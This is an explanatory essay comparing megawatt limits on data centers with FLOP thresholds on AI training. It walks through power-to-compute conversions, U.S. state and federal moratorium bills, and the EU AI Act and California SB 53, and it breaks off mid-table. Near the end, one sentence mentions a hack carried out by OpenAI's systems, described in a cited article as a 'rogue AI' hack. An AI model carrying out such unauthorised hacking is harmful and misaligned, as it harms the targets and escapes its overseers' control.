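# Megawatt limits on data centers compared with FLOP limits on AI training

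## What megawatts and FLOP measure, and how to convert one into the other

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Developers train a large AI model by using thousands of specialized chips to adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months, in data centers that draw a great deal of electricity. The chips and the power supply are physical and expensive, so a government can find and count them more easily than it can inspect software. A law that restrains large-scale AI this way needs a threshold for what it covers. A *megawatt line* covers a facility according to how much electrical power it draws or can draw. A *FLOP line* covers a model according to the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. These operations are the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of the work of training.

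### Power, energy and overhead

Watts measure power, the rate at which equipment uses electricity. Watt-hours measure energy, the amount it uses over a period. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) equates 100 MW with the needs of about 80,000 American households. The same report cites estimates that training one large AI model took 25.3 MW of power and training another took 50 gigawatt-hours of energy. A steady draw of 25.3 MW adds up to 50 gigawatt-hours in about 82 days, and a 500 MW site would use as much in about four. A megawatt limit applies only to the rate, so a site just under the limit can use any amount of energy given enough time.

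A data center's power can be measured in several ways. *Rated capacity* is the most power the facility is built to draw. *Peak demand* is the highest power it actually draws over a measured period. Average draw is lower still. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, follows 99 large AI data centers and puts typical average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site with a rated capacity of 25 MW might therefore average 15 to 20 MW, so whether a 20 MW threshold covers it depends on which measure the statute uses. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, a facility meets the bill's power test if either its rated capacity or its peak load exceeds 20 MW.

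Much of the electricity a data center uses never reaches an AI chip. Engineers measure the building's overhead with *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the ratio of all the power a facility uses to the power its computing equipment uses. A small server room may have a PUE of 2. For AI data centers at full load, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. Cooling uses much of the power that doesn't go to computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.4, a 20 MW facility has about 14 MW left for computing equipment, and some of that goes to ordinary processors, memory and network switches. For one recent Nvidia system, Epoch AI multiplies factors of 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for equipment outside the servers and 1.4 for the building, which gives 2.44 watts at the facility for every watt at the chip.

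A drafter therefore has to specify where to measure power. Epoch AI's 99 sites total 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment alone and 20.4 gigawatts for whole facilities.

### Operations, speed and utilization

FLOP is a total number of floating-point operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for the plural of the total and "FLOPS" for the speed. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention regulatory proposals of both kinds, 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster of chips and 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) for a training run. Power and energy differ in the same way, so megawatts and FLOP/s are rates, while megawatt-hours and FLOP are amounts. Comparing a megawatt limit with a FLOP limit is thus a little like comparing a speed limit with a limit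 on the length of a journey, and converting between them requires a duration.

A *capacity line* would use computing speed, measured in FLOP/s or in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed as the hardware. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

Chips in a real training run achieve only part of the maximum speed on their data sheet, and that share is called *utilization*. It equals the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) that the system processes each second, times the operations each token requires, divided by the maximum speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives a usual range of 20% to 60%. Chips lose time moving data through memory and waiting for the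 results of other calculations. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that when memory is the bottleneck, a chip can register as busy while its useful arithmetic falls. Its power draw is then a poor guide to the FLOP it delivers.

The same chips also do *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Epoch AI estimated that a 500-token chatbot answer takes about 10^14 FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP would be enough for a hundred billion such answers. A FLOP limit on training excludes nearly all inference, however much of it there is. One exception is inference that produces training data, since the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, counts the computation used for privately generated training data. A megawatt limit covers both training and inference because they use the same electricity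 supply.

### Trigger, bar and cap

A law can use a number in three ways. A *trigger* imposes a duty, such as reporting, on activity above the line but leaves the activity lawful. The 10^25 FLOP figure in the EU's AI Act works this way. A *bar* forbids activity above the line. The 20 MW figure in the Senate bill is used in a bar, where it helps define the data centers whose construction would have to stop. A *cap* limits a total across a company, a country or the world, such as the limits on chip production and quotas on computing use that Al Ramiah and colleagues list.

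Either unit can serve in any of these roles, but a bar is easy to mistake for a cap. A bar on new sites above 20 MW does not limit how many smaller sites anyone builds. Fifty sites of 19 MW each would be legal and would together draw 950 MW, more than all but two of the largest AI data centers Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI acknowledges in its methodology that the many sites under 100 MW, which are harder to discover, could add up to significant amounts of AI computing. A drafter can narrow the gap by treating connected sites under common ownership as one, as the Senate bill does, though this does not affect truly separate sites. Similarly, a bar on training runs above 10^26 FLOP permits any number of runs at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Limiting the total requires a cap, and a regulator enforcing a cap must keep a running count of everything under it, including the small sites and runs it could ignore under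 a bar.

### The conversion, step by step

Getting from megawatts to FLOP takes two formulas:

- Chips = facility power ÷ power per chip, including overhead
- Training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

The second is the European Commission's formula for developers who estimate their training total from hardware records. Nvidia's H100 is a convenient example because its specifications are public and developers have published results from large runs on it. Suppose each H100 accounts for 1.4 kilowatts (kW) of the facility's power, has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves 40% utilization.

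A 50 MW (50,000 kW) facility can power about 36,000 chips at 1.4 kW per chip. Their combined peak speed is about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, of which 40%, or about 1.4 × 10^19, is useful. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, the facility performs about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 8 days and 10^26 in about 81. A 20 MW facility can power about 14,000 chips and takes about 20 and 203 days to reach the same totals.

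Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, allows a rough check. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 H100s and about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, cite 41% utilization for the main phase. With these figures, the second formula gives about 65 days, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues consider normal for a leading model. At 1.4 kW per chip, the run needed about 23 MW. So a facility slightly above a 20 MW threshold was enough to train a model with nearly four times the FLOP that triggers the EU's rules.

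### How firm the inputs are

Power per chip is probably the least certain of the three assumptions. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, but estimates differ on how much to add for everything around it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes to its database of chip clusters, multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82 for other hardware and by an average PUE, which was 1.14 for specialized AI facilities in 2023. That gives 1.45 kW, close to the figure above. Epoch's current method for data centers adds 14% for equipment outside the servers and uses the peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, which gives about 1.7 to 2.0 kW per chip for an H100 server. The higher range suits a limit on rated capacity, because a building needs enough cooling for its hottest days, while the lower figure is closer to ordinary operation. At 2.0 kW per chip, a 50 MW facility holds 25,000 H100s instead of 36,000.

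A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. The European Commission's H100 example uses 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15, which is the speed for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, the chip runs about twice as fast. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally whatever the precision, so a developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits approaches a FLOP limit faster without drawing more power. In practice, the gain is smaller. In Patel and Nishball's tests with Llama 3 405B, utilization was about 54% at 16 bits and 43% at 8 bits, so the useful speed rose by about 60%. Some published conversions give much shorter training times because they assume 8-bit training. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumes 8-bit training at 40% utilization and calculates that 10^25 FLOP takes 3.47 million chip-hours, which the 50 MW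 facility would complete in four days.

Utilization of 40% is a fair middle value for H100s, but at 20%, the bottom of the range that Erben and colleagues give, every run would take twice as long. Newer hardware does not guarantee a high useful speed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 21.9 days of initial training on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The model uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues recommend an approximation of six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip averaged roughly 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than the 4 × 10^14 that the example assumes for the older H100. The table applies these variations to the H100 example, one at a time.

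| Facility and assumptions | Chips | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW, 1.4 kW per chip, 16-bit, 40% utilization | 36,000 | 8 | 81 |
| 20 MW, same assumptions | 14,000 | 20 | 203 |
| 50 MW, but 2.0 kW per chip | 25,000 | 12 | 116 |
| 50 MW, but 8-bit at 43% utilization | 36,000 | 4 | 38 |
| 50 MW, but 20% utilization | 36,000 | 16 | 162 |

The same calculation can be reversed to find how much power a training run needs. Under the original assumptions, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days requires about 4 MW of H100s, and reaching 10^26 requires about 40 MW. Finishing in 10 days requires ten times as much power. A developer could therefore cross the EU's trigger over 100 days while staying well below a 20 MW threshold, and a 20 MW site running for a year could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, which lowers all of these power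 figures.

Megawatts can't be converted into FLOP, or FLOP into megawatts, unless the law or the regulator also specifies the time, the chip and the utilization. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their own training totals to within 30%, but an outsider who knows only that a facility draws 50 MW and is full of H100s faces, on the table's figures, a fourfold range in how quickly it could reach 10^25 FLOP. The outsider also has to find out whether the chips are being used to train a model or to serve customers.

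## The case for a megawatt line on facilities

A regulator can apply a megawatt line without knowing whether a site's chips are training a model or serving customers. This suits the politicians who have proposed such lines, because they want to restrain both. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the U.S. Senate bill with the 20 MW figure, in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. Legislators in Maine and New York passed bills with 20 MW thresholds, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, chose 50 MW for an executive order.

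### The sponsors' reasons and the status of their proposals

The official title of Sanders's bill gives its purpose as protecting the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence". Its findings cite AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, several executives' predictions of mass job losses, and Oracle founder Larry Ellison's description of an AI-powered surveillance state. The bill would halt construction until Congress passed laws requiring federal review of AI products before release, sharing the economic gains with workers, and preventing new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. One of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium, which has no expiry date.

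Ocasio-Cortez makes a similar case in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). She points to surveillance by immigration authorities, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills, and wants construction to stop until there is a framework for the "existential harm" that AI poses. The announcement describes the same kind of freeze as the Senate bill, with the same broad conditions for lifting it, but gives no size threshold, so it's unclear whether the two definitions match. It also describes a ban on the "expansion" of existing data centers, while the Senate text bars "upgrading" them. The difference could matter because upgrading could include replacing old chips in a building that stays the same size.

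The state sponsors put more weight on local effects. In the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill* (2026), State Senator Kristen Gonzalez argued that AI was driving demand for very large data centers, and that approving them without new rules risked raising utility bills and straining the grid. Her bill is the Senate version of A11560, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026). Network World (2026) reported that Maine's bill, LD 307, would have barred state and local agencies from permitting data centers drawing 20 MW or more until about October 2027.

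Of all these measures, only Hochul's order has taken effect. Maine's governor vetoed LD 307 in April 2026. New York's legislature passed A11560 in June, but on December 2 *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill was still making its way to Hochul's desk and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it. Texas Governor Greg Abbott instead targeted grid connections, ordering regulators in August 2026 to freeze approvals for data centers seeking them until the state completes an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). The watchdog group Good Jobs First counted at least 63 local moratorium actions, 54 of which had passed, according to the newsletter Debate Arguments.

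### Why a building is easier to regulate than a training run

A developer needs land, permits and a large power supply before any chip runs, so a government can learn of a planned data center while there is still time to stop it. Hochul's Executive Order No. 62 cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests waiting for a grid connection in New York as of May 2026. More than 8 of those gigawatts entered the queue in 2025. The queue amounts to more than half the combined capacity of all the large AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks.

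A11560 uses this early notice by defining a data center to include a site that has only applied for electric, gas or water service, or has caused a utility to spend money preparing to serve it. Including gas and water is useful because some developers plan to generate their own electricity. A site that burns piped gas in its own turbines may never apply for a grid connection, but it would still need gas service.

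The federal bill would also let the Secretary of Energy check what developers report by issuing subpoenas, demanding written answers and inspecting sites. The Secretary could make future permits conditional on compliance. An inspector can look at transformers and cooling equipment without seeing a company's code or its customers' data. To address the concern that developers would build abroad instead, the bill would prohibit exports of chips and computers for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws.

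These advantages are smaller than they first appear. Utilities meter electricity, but outsiders don't necessarily see the readings. Randolph (2026) reports in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* that figures for individual facilities are often inconsistent or unavailable to the public. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told her that data and transparency are the hardest part of New York's task. Grid requests also predict construction poorly. According to ISOC LIVE, in *New York State E.O. 62*, one of the order's concerns is that utilities will invest to serve demand that never fully appears.

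Permits also give a government control only over projects that need them. Hochul's order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to hold applications for discretionary environmental permits, but it does not affect local permits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) points out that the order's effect on a project therefore depends largely on which approvals the project needs. A 60 MW site that needed no discretionary permit from the department could go ahead. The federal bill avoids this gap by barring construction itself.

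The stronger argument, at least for these sponsors, is that a megawatt limit covers both training and inference. Many of the harms they describe, including job losses, surveillance, deepfakes and higher electric bills, come from AI in use. A limit on training would leave companies free to run as many copies of a finished model as they could power. A limit on new facilities also constrains growth in use, and nobody has to classify the work on each chip as training or inference.

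### The federal definition, clause by clause

The Senate bill covers a facility on a single site or on connected sites, under common ownership or control, if it meets either of two tests:

- *Use test*: the facility is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale".
- *Equipment test*: the facility has a rated capacity or peak load above 20 MW, and it is also designed or equipped either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or to cool individual components with liquid.

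The use test contains no power figure, so a site under 20 MW isn't automatically exempt. A 19 MW site could hold more than 13,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each, and a regulator could reasonably call that AI "at scale". The same reasoning could apply to a chain of 19 MW sites built to stay under the line. But the bill doesn't define "at scale", so a court could read the phrase broadly or narrowly, and a developer planning a 10 MW site couldn't tell from the text whether it was legal.

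The equipment test is more predictable because a building's electrical and cooling plans show, before construction, how much power it could draw and how much could reach each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. No one can observe how the building is used at that stage, and its owner might describe it as general cloud capacity.

Twenty kilowatts can power about two H100 servers. Excluding the building's overhead, each chip and its share of the other hardware use about 1.27 kW, so a standard eight-chip server needs about 10 kW. Newer systems easily exceed 20 kW. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, puts 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack.

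An operator could avoid the equipment test by putting one air-cooled H100 server in each rack and limiting the wiring to match. A 25 MW site would then need roughly 2,200 racks instead of 1,100, along with more floor space and longer cables. This wouldn't work with newer, denser systems. The use test might still apply to such a site, depending on what "at scale" means.

The wording can also include too many facilities. The threshold for racks refers to "a single server rack", and the liquid-cooling clause has no minimum number of racks. Under a literal reading, a 25 MW data center full of ordinary web servers would count as an AI data center if it had one dense rack.

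### The New York and Maine thresholds

New York's legislature used three sizes because A11560 does much more than pause permits. The table sets its thresholds beside the others.

| Measure | Threshold | How it describes power | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill, equipment test | Over 20 MW | Rated capacity or peak load | No construction or upgrading |
| Executive Order 62 | 50 MW or more | "Consume or can consume" | State holds environmental permit applications |
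| A11560 | 1 MW or more | Peak demand | Energy-efficiency goals |
| A11560 | 5 MW or more | Peak load or demand | Renewable-energy and labor rules |
| A11560 | 20 MW or more | Peak demand | One-year permit pause, hearings, separate utility rates, payments to host communities |
| LD 307 (vetoed) | 20 MW or more | Power drawn | No state or local permits until about October 2027 |

Under A11560, a data center could still go ahead at 5 MW, but reaching that size would trigger requirements. It would have to get at least a third of its electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90 percent from 2040. Its builders would generally have to pay prevailing wages and use American iron and steel. At 20 MW, the bill would also bar the environmental department from issuing new approvals to the site for a year. Exemptions and rules for existing projects narrow both New York measures.

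The table's descriptions of power are not equivalent. A planned site has no measured peak demand, so an official applying A11560 would have to rely on the developer's projection or utility request. A developer could request 19 MW for a building with space and cooling for much more. The order's phrase "consume or can consume", which Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* also quotes, is closer to rated capacity. A site able to draw 60 MW falls under the order even if its owner plans to draw only 40 MW.

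A11560 also leaves unclear which uses of power count toward its threshold for large data centers. A data center must have at least 1 MW of peak demand for computing, data processing, web hosting, streaming support or related services. A "large data center" must be a data center with a peak demand of at least 20 MW, but the bill doesn't repeat the list of uses for this threshold. A corporate campus with a 2 MW server room and 25 MW of total demand might therefore count as large, which the sponsors probably didn't intend. The Business Council of New York State objects to the bill's definition in *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A.11560 (Rules/Barrett)* and calls its mandates "expansive and unworkable".

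### Twenty megawatts or fifty

Hochul signed her order, with its 50 MW line, on July 14, 2026, about six weeks after the legislature passed A11560, which set the line at 20 MW. Assemblymember Anna Kelles, one of the legislators behind the bill, defends the lower figure. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, she calls the order a step in the right direction but argues that facilities below 50 MW can still have significant economic and environmental effects. By the Congressional Research Service's equivalence, a 20 MW site uses as much power as about 16,000 American households, and a 50 MW site as much as about 40,000. Either would be a major new customer for a small upstate utility.

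Hochul's reasons explain why she wanted a pause better than they explain the 50 MW threshold. In *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (King, 2026), she promises the strongest standards in the nation and says they would address rising utility bills and the depletion of natural resources. ISOC LIVE's summary of the order adds concerns about growth in electricity demand, water supplies, noise and air quality. None of these concerns is specific to 50 MW. Her office says the order targets "hyperscale" data centers, an industry term for the very largest, but that term doesn't imply a 50 MW threshold either. Gonzalez's office uses it for sites above 20 MW in the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*.

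The higher figure lets mid-sized projects continue during the state's environmental review, which may be a sensible compromise for a pause of uncertain length. Hochul has described the pause as lasting about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline. The pause ends when the Department of Public Service finishes the review.

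Kelles is right that a 30 MW site can do real harm, but her argument would also support a line at 10 MW, because environmental harm doesn't start at a particular size. Eric Sjöstedt, a researcher at Virginia Tech whom Randolph interviewed, warns against a "blanket solution" because a facility's effects vary with its location, power source and cooling system. A 30 MW site that evaporates scarce water could do more damage than a 60 MW site elsewhere. The choice between 20 and 50 MW is mainly about how many projects the state is willing to delay.

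The gap between the two numbers is large for AI. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B needed about 23 MW. A new site of that size would be above A11560's line but less than half of Hochul's. Under Hochul's order, a developer could build a 49 MW site with about 35,000 H100s, more than twice as many as Meta used.

### What counts as one facility

Developers can split projects to stay under a threshold, so the rules for counting buildings together matter almost as much as the threshold itself. The three surviving measures use different rules.

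The federal bill combines buildings on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" if the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them. The order combines facilities on the same site or on contiguous sites, and ISOC LIVE's summary of the order's definition includes no ownership test. A11560 requires common ownership or control and combines facilities only "at the same site". The New York State Senate's published version defines control broadly, as the power to direct an entity's management through shares, contracts or other means.

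Suppose a company builds two 15 MW halls on adjoining lots and puts each in its own subsidiary. Under the federal bill's equipment test, they form one 30 MW facility because the lots are adjacent and the same parent controls both. The subsidiaries make no difference under A11560 either, but the bill doesn't define "site", so the company could argue that the lots are two sites of 15 MW each. Under Hochul's order, the halls count together, but their total is below 50 MW.

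Suppose two unrelated companies each build 30 MW on neighboring lots. The order, read literally, could treat them as a single 60 MW group, so one company's project might have to wait because of its neighbor's. The federal bill would assess each company separately, although both would exceed 20 MW anyway.

In many data centers, a landlord supplies power and cooling to several tenants. The federal bill applies "regardless of whether the site is a single-occupant or multi-occupant facility", so a landlord's 30 MW building counts as one 30 MW facility even if ten tenants use 3 MW each.

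"Otherwise connected" is the least certain phrase in the federal definition. It might require a physical link such as a shared road or private power line. If a fiber-optic cable is enough, a company's halls could count as one very large facility even if they were many miles apart. Under a narrow reading, each hall would count as a separate facility, even if the company used them together to train one model.

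A megawatt threshold needs a rule for expansions, and A11560 has two. Its wage rules apply to an expansion that brings a data center's total demand to 5 MW or more. It requires payments to host communities for an existing large data center only when an expansion adds at least 20 MW. An owner could add 19 MW at a time and avoid the payments, unless regulators treated the stages as one expansion. A threshold is harder to avoid if it counts total demand after each expansion, as the wage rules do.

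All three measures combine buildings by location, unless "otherwise connected" is read broadly. This makes sense for noise, water and local power lines, which depend on what is built in one place, but it makes less sense for AI because a company can serve the same model from data centers in ten towns.

### Is the number about AI at all?

Critics of a megawatt line can object that its thresholds come from concern about the grid and the environment, and have little to do with the danger of any AI system. This is clearly true of New York. The state's review covers energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and Kelles defends 20 MW on economic and environmental grounds. The order does list technical features, including cooling for "high-density computing loads", backup power and cybersecurity, but it joins them with "and/or", so nearly any large data center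 would qualify.

The federal bill is a harder case because most of its findings are about AI, but none of them connects 20 MW to a level of danger, and the figure is the same as in A11560 and LD 307. The bill regulates buildings, although one finding quotes the 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, whose signatories asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That request based its line on what a model could do.

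Supporters can reply that the rack and cooling requirements make up for this by narrowing a general power limit to the equipment that AI needs. This is partly right, because racks of ordinary servers for websites, email and file storage often use well under 20 kW and rely on air cooling, so the requirements distinguish many conventional data centers from modern AI sites. But supercomputers for weather forecasting and physics also have dense, liquid-cooled racks. The requirements identify high-density computing, most of which is now AI, and they can't distinguish a site that trains powerful models from one that runs customer-service chatbots.

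The test also doesn't make 20 MW the right threshold. A site of that size can reach the EU's trigger in about three weeks, so the figure isn't absurd for AI. But the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks average about 206 MW, ten times the bill's threshold. Someone worried only about the most powerful models could set the line much higher and still cover the sites with the most computing. A low line is easier to defend for someone who also cares about local burdens or expects developers to split their projects.

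The larger weakness of a construction ban as a restraint on dangerous models is that it doesn't limit how companies use the data centers they already have. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for one training run at 40% utilization, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two days, without building or upgrading anything.

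## The case for a FLOP line on training runs

A FLOP line at 10^25 would cover that two-day run at Colossus 2. It would also cover the same run in a rented data center or spread across several sites, because regulators would count the total operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that this total, which they call training compute, is the best available measure for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve regulators' attention. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article from the Institute for Law and AI, reaches much the same view.

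### Why count operations

The argument starts from *scaling laws*, the regular relationships researchers have found between training computation and model quality. As a developer uses more computation, parameters and data, the model's *loss* (its error in predicting text it hasn't seen) falls smoothly. The model's abilities also improve, but less predictably. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

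Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. The Institute replies that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter because, for example, a sum is either right or wrong. On either view, a FLOP total predicts a model's general capability fairly well but is a poor guide to which dangerous tasks it will be able to do.

A developer can also estimate a run's total FLOP before training starts, because it chooses the number of parameters and the amount of data in advance. It can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that such tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of, which is one reason they prefer a compute threshold as the trigger for a pause.

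Heim and Koessler also think the measure is hard to evade. A developer can stay under the line by using less computation, but it will then usually get a less capable model, which is what the regulator wanted. Better algorithms weaken this argument over time.

Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more, so a high FLOP line exempts small developers. Under the earlier H100 assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and 10^26 takes about 70 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the runs cost $14 million and $140 million, and few universities could pay for either.

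David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, disputes this for the lower figure. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objected on November 30 that a proposed federal cutoff at 10^25 would burden smaller developers and favor richer ones. He put the leading models at around 10^27. He has a point about cost, because a well-funded startup can afford $14 million. How serious the burden is depends on the duties imposed above the line. A legislature can also protect small companies by adding a second condition, such as minimum revenue.

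### A first filter

Heim and Koessler call their own measure, training compute, a "crude proxy" for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. Some models trained with enormous amounts of computation are harmless, and a small model trained on certain biological data might be dangerous.

They therefore want regulators to use a FLOP line as an initial filter. A developer whose training run crosses it should have to notify the government and study the model's risks. Tests of the model's abilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, provided it could lift them if they proved unnecessary. The two authors also think most AI rules should not depend on training compute. The Institute for Law and AI likewise describes the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

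This is a good argument for using a FLOP line to trigger paperwork and tests, but a much weaker one for using it to ban training runs. If the line wrongly catches a harmless model, a trigger takes some of the developer's time and money, while a ban keeps everyone from having the model.

### The laws and their status

The laws that use FLOP lines are all triggers.

| Measure | Training threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
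|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Publish safety information, report critical incidents; protections for whistleblowers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 |
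| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 operations | Notify the federal government, report on security, share test results | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The company that develops the model and puts it on the market, called the *provider*, can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk. It can change the figure through a delegated act, which, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out, doesn't need the full Parliament's approval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the figure to 10^26.

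California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting both kinds of operations stops developers from avoiding the threshold by switching number formats. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a full safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition by raising the revenue condition from $100 million, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation.

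*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. That is close to the role Heim and Koessler have in mind. In mid-November, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) concluded that SB 53 was still the only California law in force that put safety duties on frontier developers. The state's newer audit laws don't require any frontier developer to be audited.

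New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The version the legislature passed that June also covered some models made by *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. A simple FLOP threshold can miss such models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law.

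President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was the first of these measures. It set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a separate one for computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

California may soon change its approach. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on November 18 for mandatory outside testing, emergency shutdown orders and baseline standards for all AI companies. If "all" is literal, the 10^26 FLOP line would no longer determine which companies must meet the basic rules, though it could still determine which face the stricter ones. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work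 with the legislature on the proposals from January, and that Representative Lori Trahan has released a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for AI rules.

A well-placed threshold does little good if the duties it triggers are too narrow. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 didn't apply to a hack by OpenAI's systems. OpenAI is the sort of company the threshold was meant to cover, so the gap was probably in the law's other definitions.

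### What goes into the count

A developer first *pretrains* a model on a large body of text, then improves it with smaller, more specialized rounds of training. These include *fine-tuning* on selected examples and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The Institute for Law and AI found no agreed standard for which of these stages to count toward a model's training compute. Published estimates of that compute usually include only the final pretraining run.

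Heim and Koessler would have regulators count only pretraining compute, for three reasons. The scaling laws they rely on describe pretraining. Later training used little compute when they wrote in 2024, usually about 1% of the pretraining total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. And many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a regulator who counted every round would have to keep updating the total.

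Their second reason is weaker now because developers put far more computation into reinforcement learning. Both methods of counting can also understate the effect of improvements made after pretraining. They cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 20. If a developer gets that gain for 1% more computation, including the 1% hardly changes the total.

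Lawmakers have mostly chosen the broader count. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes all computation intended to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data (training material written by another model) and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines exclude computation used to generate synthetic data that others have made public. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run.

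### A run that crosses the EU's line

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. One of its older models, of the same size, wrote 1 trillion of those tokens. During reinforcement learning, the new model then writes another trillion tokens of attempts and trains on them.

Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, because the computer doesn't have to work backward through the model to adjust its parameters.

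| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 0.4 × 10^24 | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^12) | 8.4 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
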